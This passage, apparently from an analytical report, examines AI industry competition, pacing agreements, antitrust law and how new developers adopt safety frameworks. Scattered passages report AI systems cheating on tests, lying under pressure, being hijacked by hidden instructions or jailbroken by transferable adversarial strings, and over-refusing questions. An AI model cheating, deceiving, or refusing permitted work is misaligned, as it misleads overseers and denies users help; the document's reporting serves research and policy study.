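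In their model, paying a laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that receives a single payment can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to be a threat, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Knowledge-sharing deals can work even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

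Whether a leader and a laggard can coordinate depends on the gap between them. If minor advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard to coordinate when the laggard is far enough behind. If minor advances and finishing first are both valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

Stafford and Trager consider two states, and it is unclear how well the idea would work with twenty companies. Knowledge is easy to copy, so a leader could share the same discovery with ten laggards almost as easily as with one. But it would have to check that all ten kept their promises, and founders might start new companies just to qualify for the deal. Sharing without a promise in return can have the opposite effect, as Meta's Llama models did in China.

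### Who took part in actual attempts

| Attempt | Incumbents involved | Entrants involved | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | none among these six | none |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | mostly staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | some staff of Thinking Machines Lab; Ilya Sutskever | none; asks for the means to set one |
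| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Elon Musk of xAI | proposed, not agreed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | xAI | none |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | none directly | none directly | none |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This kind of cooperation is comparatively easy because a member that learns of a new attack can fix its own models without giving up any competitive advantage.

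The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit their employers. However, OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the means to do so, according to a statement relayed by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

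Support came almost entirely from four companies. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,116 of the 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. At least six of the other 18 came from Thinking Machines Lab, including its chief scientist, John Schulman, whose name comes first. Four more worked for Microsoft, Amazon and a company called Inherent. That leaves at most eight from all other companies combined, including xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers. Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence also signed, according to Willison, who gives a later total of 1,324. Chinese staff had little reason to sign a request to the American government, so their absence is weak evidence of their views.

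Amodei went further in September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all voiced support, and that critics warned of government intervention that would mainly protect incumbents. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

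Admitting evaluators is the easiest part of Amodei's plan because a company can do it without waiting for anyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators also make an agreed pace, the harder part of the plan, easier to sustain. But evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see what Moonshot or Safe Superintelligence is training.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg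 drafted the Trump AI accord*, which may help explain why it contains no limit on speed.

The accord covers the four leading developers in the October standings, and xAI. Moonshot, in fifth place, did not sign, and neither did any other Chinese company, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab. For audits, their absence affects only the safety of their own models. It would matter more for a speed limit, because they could use the time to catch up. In Gan's model, audits that raised every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent.

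Entrants have joined less demanding agreements. For example, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu all signed the Seoul commitments on safety policies in 2024. But companies that are behind, such as Moonshot or Mistral, would have little reason to welcome an equal limit on everyone's development speed, because it would fix the current ranking. They would gain from a limit on the leaders alone, but the leaders would be giving up their advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy is of this second kind, with the leader holding back while the follower races until it catches up.

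The US–China channel is an agreement between governments. After a September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. China confirmed the dialogue under a different name. Neither government has announced a limit on development.

### What competition law allows

Companies that agreed on a pace of AI development could break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts normally rule the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits. A joint delay of new models could look much like such an agreement.

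Good intentions are not a reliable defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. European law also covers agreements on technology, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the cartel. A pact on AI would differ in that it would hold back a technology that might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have reduced it. Authorities would still have to judge which kind of agreement they were dealing with.

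Companies have more freedom when they set safety standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs benefits against harms. But he also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, so a request for legislation, like the staff letter's request for government help, is safer than a private pact. If a law set the pace, the companies would not need an agreement.

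An agreement among the three leading developers would be easier to reach than one among twenty, but it would restrict competition more because those three have the best models and much of the market.

### Whether the leaders could agree without the rest

If only the most capable models are dangerous, only their developers need to slow down. At the end of October there were three such developers, which is within Selten's limit and close to the number the experiments suggest is manageable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the risk depends only on the most capable firm.

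However, a small agreement would work only until outsiders caught up. The best open-weight models are probably four to eight months behind the leaders. If the leaders stopped and everyone else continued at the leaders' previous speed, an outsider would catch up in four to eight months. If the leaders continued at half speed, it would take eight to 16 months. Catching up could take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy.

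Developers may also object to rules that the leading companies settle without them, and even willing developers can't easily follow rules they can't read. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result.

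Once an outside developer caught up with the leaders, they would have to include it or give up the agreement. Going by the October standings, Meta and Moonshot would be the next to join, so the group would soon need a Chinese member. The American and Chinese governments could make this easier by each binding its own developers, so that two parties would negotiate instead of some twenty companies. China's registration rules already give its government some of the means to do this. Mistral would be outside such a deal unless the European Union joined as a third party.

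## Whether new developers adopt existing safety norms

A safety norm is easier for a company to adopt than a limit on speed, because the company can publish its test results without waiting for its rivals. To adopt a norm, a new developer signs a commitment, publishes a safety framework that explains how it will keep the commitment, and then follows the framework. Outsiders can check in minutes whether a company has signed the commitment and published a framework, but they often learn whether it follows the framework only after something has gone wrong.

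METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first safety frameworks to September 2023, when xAI and Mistral were already several months old. Both companies therefore entered the field before such frameworks were an established practice.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists xAI, Mistral and Zhipu among them. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

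Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. A month after the French summit opened on 10 February 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia. By December both had published frontier safety policies, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. METR still listed nothing from Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

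| Entrant | Seoul commitments | Public safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | signed in May 2024 | draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| Mistral | signed in May 2024 | none by June 2026 |
| 01.AI | joined later | none by December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | none by June 2026 |
| Moonshot, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | did not sign | none on METR's list of December 2025 |

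Only one of the three entrants that signed has published a framework, and it was six months late. Of the other 17 signatories, 11 have published one. Three companies are too few to establish a difference between entrants and the other signatories. 01.AI's missing framework matters less because the company has stopped training its largest models, but Mistral has released several large models since it signed.

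Breaking the promise is also common among older companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, counts eight signatories that failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese ones. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025 and found that most of the original 16 had missed at least one part of the promise. Its examples were Mistral, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published a framework.

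The 12 published frameworks commit companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. A newcomer that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, well above any existing framework. The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

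### xAI's safety record

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.

Grok 4 followed on 9 July without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the omission with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both work for competitors, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI did not publish the results,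 and outsiders could not judge whether the tests were any good.

Some incumbents had set a poor example that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, its name for a similar document. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised one on 2 April but had not published it a week later. The delay lasted about three weeks, compared with six for xAI. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool came weeks after the product, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Marks acknowledged problems with the other laboratories' practices too, but said that they at least documented some safety tests.

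On 20 August 2025, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and the final version of its own framework. The framework covers two main risks, malicious use and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, it identifies five steps at which xAI's models should refuse detailed help.

xAI's framework also sets some numerical limits, which most frameworks lack. One requires that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will say things it does not believe, before xAI deploys it. Grok 4 lied 43 per cent of the time, according to its model card. With a limit this loose, a company can follow its framework without being especially careful.

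xAI published model cards for later models, including Grok 4.1, so it did adopt the norm after the criticism. Independent reviewers were still unimpressed in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) quotes one who found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, such as the lack of any data on whether its models can automate AI research. The reviewers also found that the framework names nobody with the authority to stop a release and has no procedure for what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The index used the version of August 2025.

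Reviewers also criticised xAI because users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including minors. Testing for foreseeable misuse and acting on the results might have prevented this, though a system card would not have. Before SpaceX's planned share sale, several safety groups warned in a letter that xAI's record could complicate how investors see the combined company, according to WIRED. Two former OpenAI employees co-founded one of the groups.

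### Europe's code and China's commitments

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the duties that the AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed all of it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta declined to sign any of it. Two entrants, Mistral and xAI, therefore accepted safety rules that Meta, a much larger incumbent, rejected. A company that does not sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

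Mistral has not published a framework, but it signed the code, which according to Stelling and colleagues requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that only the regulator has seen. That could make its models safer, but it would not fulfil Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish one. Mistral's leaders do not seem to consider the matter urgent. The Future of Life Institute says they consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, and in July 2025 Arthur Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act by two years.

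Chinese developers have their own safety commitments, which a research institute under China's industry ministry published in 2024. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have signed them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the text strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments, since both commit companies to testing for severe threats, being open about what models can do and having an internal organisation responsible for security. The Chinese commitments include running regular simulated attacks on company infrastructure and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk fields. None of the three companies has published a framework showing how it carries out the commitments.

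DeepSeek has published some safety results but no safety framework. Its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, included safety tests in the supplementary material. Zhipu has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but its chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of a company in the index to have signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Signing the statement has little effect on Zhipu as long as a ban is unlikely, whereas a framework would restrict the company's next release.

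Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab have made fewer promises. At its launch, Thinking Machines said it would prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, and would share code and data with outside safety researchers. Safe Superintelligence has published nothing about its safety methods beyond a general statement of its aims. It could argue that it has no product to assess, although the Seoul commitments also call for risk assessments before and during training where appropriate, because a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it.

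### How the safety indexes score entrants

For the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence until 3 June on nine companies. A panel of seven experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

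| Developer | Position in the field | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | incumbent | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | incumbent | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | incumbent | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | incumbent | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | incumbent | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | incumbent | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
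| xAI | entrant | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | entrant | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | entrant | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three entrants hold the last three places. If the order were random, this would happen one time in 84. Nationality does not explain the result, because xAI scores below all four American incumbents and DeepSeek scores below both Chinese incumbents.

A company's age explains only part of its score. Anthropic is just two years older than xAI but ranks first, probably because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. xAI scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment and on its framework, but ranks below them mainly because of its failing grade for current harms. It ranked fourth in the previous edition, six months earlier.

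The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies disclose, so it cannot always distinguish a careless company from a secretive one, and that reviewers may weigh the indicators as they like. Five companies answered its survey, none of them entrants. A missing answer can make a large difference. In late 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own account. The 2026 edition, for which xAI sent no answers, lists it as in progress.

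An earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), warned that the scoring rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese companies, partly because China regulates AI more directly. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to correct for this. DeepSeek and Mistral were also at a disadvantage because their latest models came out too late for the index.

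Another objection is that the institute scores companies on whether they support its own work. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. However, these indicators do not explain why xAI ranks below Alibaba, because neither company answered the survey or endorsed the statement.

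Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores only how much companies disclose about their training data, computing power, the use of their models and similar topics, on a scale from 0 to 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies. xAI tied for last with 14 points, and IBM came first with 95.

Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18, and Meta's from 60 to 31, according to Stanford University (2025). The average fell from 58 to 40. These figures exaggerate the decline because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies reported on themselves, while the researchers compiled reports for the other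 six, including Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Mistral had reported on itself in 2024, so its score may have fallen partly because it stopped answering questions. That is still a loss of transparency, but it is little evidence of how Mistral tests its models.

Transparency and safety also don't always go together. DeepSeek publishes detailed technical papers and its model weights, which helps outside researchers, but it has no framework for deciding when to withhold a model. Anthropic keeps its weights private but leads the safety index.

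### Whether entrants weaken the incumbents' norms

If entrants ignore a norm, incumbents may decide that keeping it would put them at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Some of the new wording explicitly mentions rivals.

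OpenAI's April 2025 clause applies when another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now considers a pause only under certain conditions, including having a significant lead over its competitors.

These two conditions concern different rivals. Anthropic's depends on its closest rival. In October, Google and OpenAI were each within a point of Anthropic, so it would not have had a significant lead even if no company had entered the field since ChatGPT. A new developer would affect this condition only if it caught up with the leaders.

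OpenAI's condition depends on a rival's safeguards, and an entrant could meet it more easily. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot enforce them. If open-weight models follow the leaders by four to eight months, one will probably match any dangerous capability of OpenAI's models within a year. OpenAI would then decide for itself whether the company that made the model counts as a frontier developer.

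OpenAI added the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, which is consistent with entrants having influenced it. But before R1's release, Anthropic had already said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. At that time, the developers most likely to do so were OpenAI and Google.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall collectively. Suppose five developers each accept any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk. If each releases one model in turn and uses the whole allowance, the risk rises by 61 per cent, although no company has broken its own rule. With three developers, it would rise by 33 per cent. In this example, having more companies makes the problem worse,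 regardless of which are new.

Incumbents can also influence entrants. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If the most respected developer weakens its policy, a new company that wants to promise as little as possible can cite that policy as a precedent. Based on the public record, the incumbents retreated more because of competition with each other than because of the companies founded since ChatGPT. Of those newer companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have mostly failed to adopt the norms themselves.

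### Which companies the law covers

Laws can make safety norms mandatory, but the EU, California and New York exempt developers below a certain size from their laws' main safety duties. The EU sets its threshold by training compute, while California and New York use both compute and revenue.

| Law | Entrants probably subject to its main safety duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
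|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | xAI, Mistral, perhaps Thinking Machines Lab | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | xAI | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | xAI | 72 hours |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Covered incidents include cases where a model causes death or injury after its developer loses control of it, or deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Future of Life Institute lists a third state law, Illinois' SB 315, as in force or due to take effect.

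The American thresholds leave out some entrants for opposite reasons. Mistral expects enough revenue to pass California's limit but has probably never trained a large enough model. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue but could soon have enough computing power. If it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, it will have to report critical incidents, but it will not have to publish a framework until its revenue passes $500 million. It plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so it could reach that goal without having to publish one.

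Based on the estimate for V3.2, DeepSeek is below all these thresholds, although the European Commission could still designate one of its models. California has no equivalent power over an individual company, so an efficient developer can stay outside the state's law no matter how capable its models become.

SB 53 legally requires the companies it covers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In 2025, xAI was spending about $1 million every 50 minutes. EU fines are a more serious threat to a company the size of SpaceX, because they can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

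Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly break its framework, unlike one that promises to halt a release when a model passes a stated score. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read already use such vague language for their most important decisions. The law would have more effect if it set some of the thresholds itself, as aviation rules do. But regulators would then have to know which scores indicate real danger, and developers do not agree on that.

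## The case for a larger field

People who favour a larger field care about who controls AI as well as how carefully developers build it. Polborn's model, in which a race gets safer as competitors join, gives them some support, but they mostly rely on other arguments. Having several developers may prevent one company or state from gaining decisive power. A firm founded for safety may improve the whole field. If developers use different methods, their systems may not all share the same flaw, and rivals may expose one another's failures.

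### Keeping power divided

If only one company had AI that was better than people at most work, it could charge what it liked, cut off customers or whole countries, and keep its best systems for itself. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a proposal to merge all Western AGI development into one project, which could create such a monopoly. It concludes, very tentatively, that the merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

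A single project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best systems, which would leave everybody else relatively weaker. The American government would probably work more closely with one project than with several, so the two would check each other less. Forethought thinks all this would make a coup easier. For example, the project's leaders could train its AI to serve them secretly, and few outsiders could detect it.

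The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho draws a similar lesson from the history of competition law in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). The US Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to limit political as well as economic power, he writes, and regulators narrowed their aim to consumer welfare only in the 1970s and 1980s. He wants them to return to the older aim. In his account, the leading AI companies could hold the rest of the economy to ransom only if they colluded. If they compete and new firms can enter, customers who distrust one company's AI can switch to another.

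Forethought also gives the case for a single project, which would end racing between Western companies and leave thieves fewer systems to attack. But China might respond by speeding up, and would have more reason to steal the project's models. A government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its AI, but Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition because the people in charge could reverse them. Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could reasonably prefer one project.

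The essay compares one project with several, so it offers little evidence on whether twenty developers are better than three. A common measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, suggests that small entrants make little difference. Regulators calculate it by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Three equal firms score 3,333. If ten new firms take 1 per cent each and the original three share the rest equally, the score is still 2,710, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines. If instead two entrants grew as large as the original three, the score would fall to 2,000.

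Competitors also have to be independent of one another, and AI companies often aren't. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI's parent company up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic earned 47 per cent of its 2025 revenue through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden*. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic. Carvalho suggests that regulators should trace who controls whom through such ties. In his example, an investor with $90 billion controls companies worth $300 billion by having each company buy 51 per cent of others.

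Power can also be concentrated inside a company. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that its seven founders will keep control through the share structure. Even with ten developers structured this way, fewer than a hundred people would make the decisions about AI.

The location of developers matters more than their number for preventing one state from gaining too much power. Carvalho argues that democracies without their own advanced AI would depend on the United States for much of their work and defence, and would struggle to tax the companies that replaced their workers. By this argument, Mistral helps more than another American neolab would, although it still depends on American chips.

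### Founding a company for safety

Anthropic is the best-known company whose founders justified starting it on safety grounds. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. The company has since called its decision to build AI anyway a "calculated bet", in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes. Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It has also long argued that some safety research requires the most capable models.

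Whether such a bet reduces risk depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the first company to build very powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but a safety-focused newcomer would have only a 10 per cent chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of being first, its entry reduces the overall risk to 17.5 per cent. But if its rivals hurry and their risk rises above 23.3 per cent, its entry raises the overall risk. The bet looks better if rivals adopt the newcomer's safety methods, because the newcomer can then reduce the risk even if another company is first.

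Some rivals have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Still, Anthropic had shown that a developer could publish such a policy and remain competitive.

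Anthropic has also put pressure on its rivals, beginning with the rumours that reportedly hastened ChatGPT's release. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* worried that the two supposedly safety-minded companies were accelerating progress by racing each other.

Competition has changed Anthropic as well. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus. That impression is hard to verify, but Anthropic's current position is clearer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone and will lose to rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A company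 with this strategy may still be more careful than its competitors, but it does not reduce the pressure on them.

Safe Superintelligence has chosen to sell nothing, which may give its researchers more time. But it has not published any methods or models, so the only example it has set so far is how it raises money. It also competes for researchers and chips, so there is more public evidence of the drawbacks of its entry than of the benefits.

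The argument can also justify one new company after another. Distrust of Google led to OpenAI, and disagreements at OpenAI led to Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Each group of founders could sincerely believe that the frontier needed a more responsible developer. But xAI now has a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so good intentions at the start were evidently not enough. A safety researcher deciding whether to leave should also consider who would do the safety work at the old company if they left.

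### Variety in methods

Carvalho argues that nobody knows the best way to develop AI, so several groups should try different approaches at once. He compares the benefit of spare capacity to having two kidneys.

Variety in AI helps if a sound system can replace or contain a faulty one. Suppose each of three systems has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. If they are so similar that they share every flaw, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three are flawed. If their flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, so a hospital that uses all three is less likely to lose all its AI tools at once. But the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 10 to 27 per cent, so variety makes things worse if one faulty system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

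The leading entrants have not brought much technical variety. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines Lab all train large language models of the same basic kind. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek's V3, and Thinking Machines used data from a Moonshot model to train Inkling. Copying is cheaper than inventing a new method, and a company that copies can show investors results sooner. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are pursuing different approaches, but neither has a public system near the frontier.

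Similar methods do lead to some shared flaws. In 2023 the computer scientist Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that disabled the models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, although those companies had trained their models separately. They rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, so differences in training gave some protection even among models of the same kind.

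Recent tests also show large differences between similar models. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting gaps in a test instead of doing the task. The rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays TechCrunch. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 51 per cent of the time. Google's larger Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, so no developer was best at everything. A customer could reduce the risk of all its models failing in the same way by using models from two incumbents, and would gain little from a third company that copied either.

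### Rivals as critics

The clearest documented case of rivals exposing each other's faults came in June and July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its models' filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic had an AI agent hold long simulated conversations with the models, including more than 1,000 for its main scores. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly dangerous requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 was too ready to agree with users, another flaw that both companies' models shared.

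OpenAI (2025) in turn found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for false statements, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful. They were worse than o3 at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, so the exchange may have been more valuable to the public than to the companies.

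The exercise had limits that would apply to most tests by rivals. All the models were already on sale, and Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. Neither company claimed that the comparison was exact, because each knew its own models better.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more such testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, but a permanent agreement has been hard to reach. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a binding agreement earlier that year. It would have covered only released models, and each side would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each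 Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an account that they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles: a tester could train its own model on a rival's outputs, and a company that ignored a rival's warning could face greater liability after an accident. Both problems would probably get worse with more testers.

Rivals' employees can also criticise a company without any agreement between the companies, as they did when xAI was late to publish a system card for Grok 4. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. He could have spoken out without another job to go to, but fewer people would take that risk.

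Customers can use the same freedom to punish developers for being cautious. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some military uses on ethical grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. With more developers, a customer that wants fewer restrictions is more likely to find a willing supplier.

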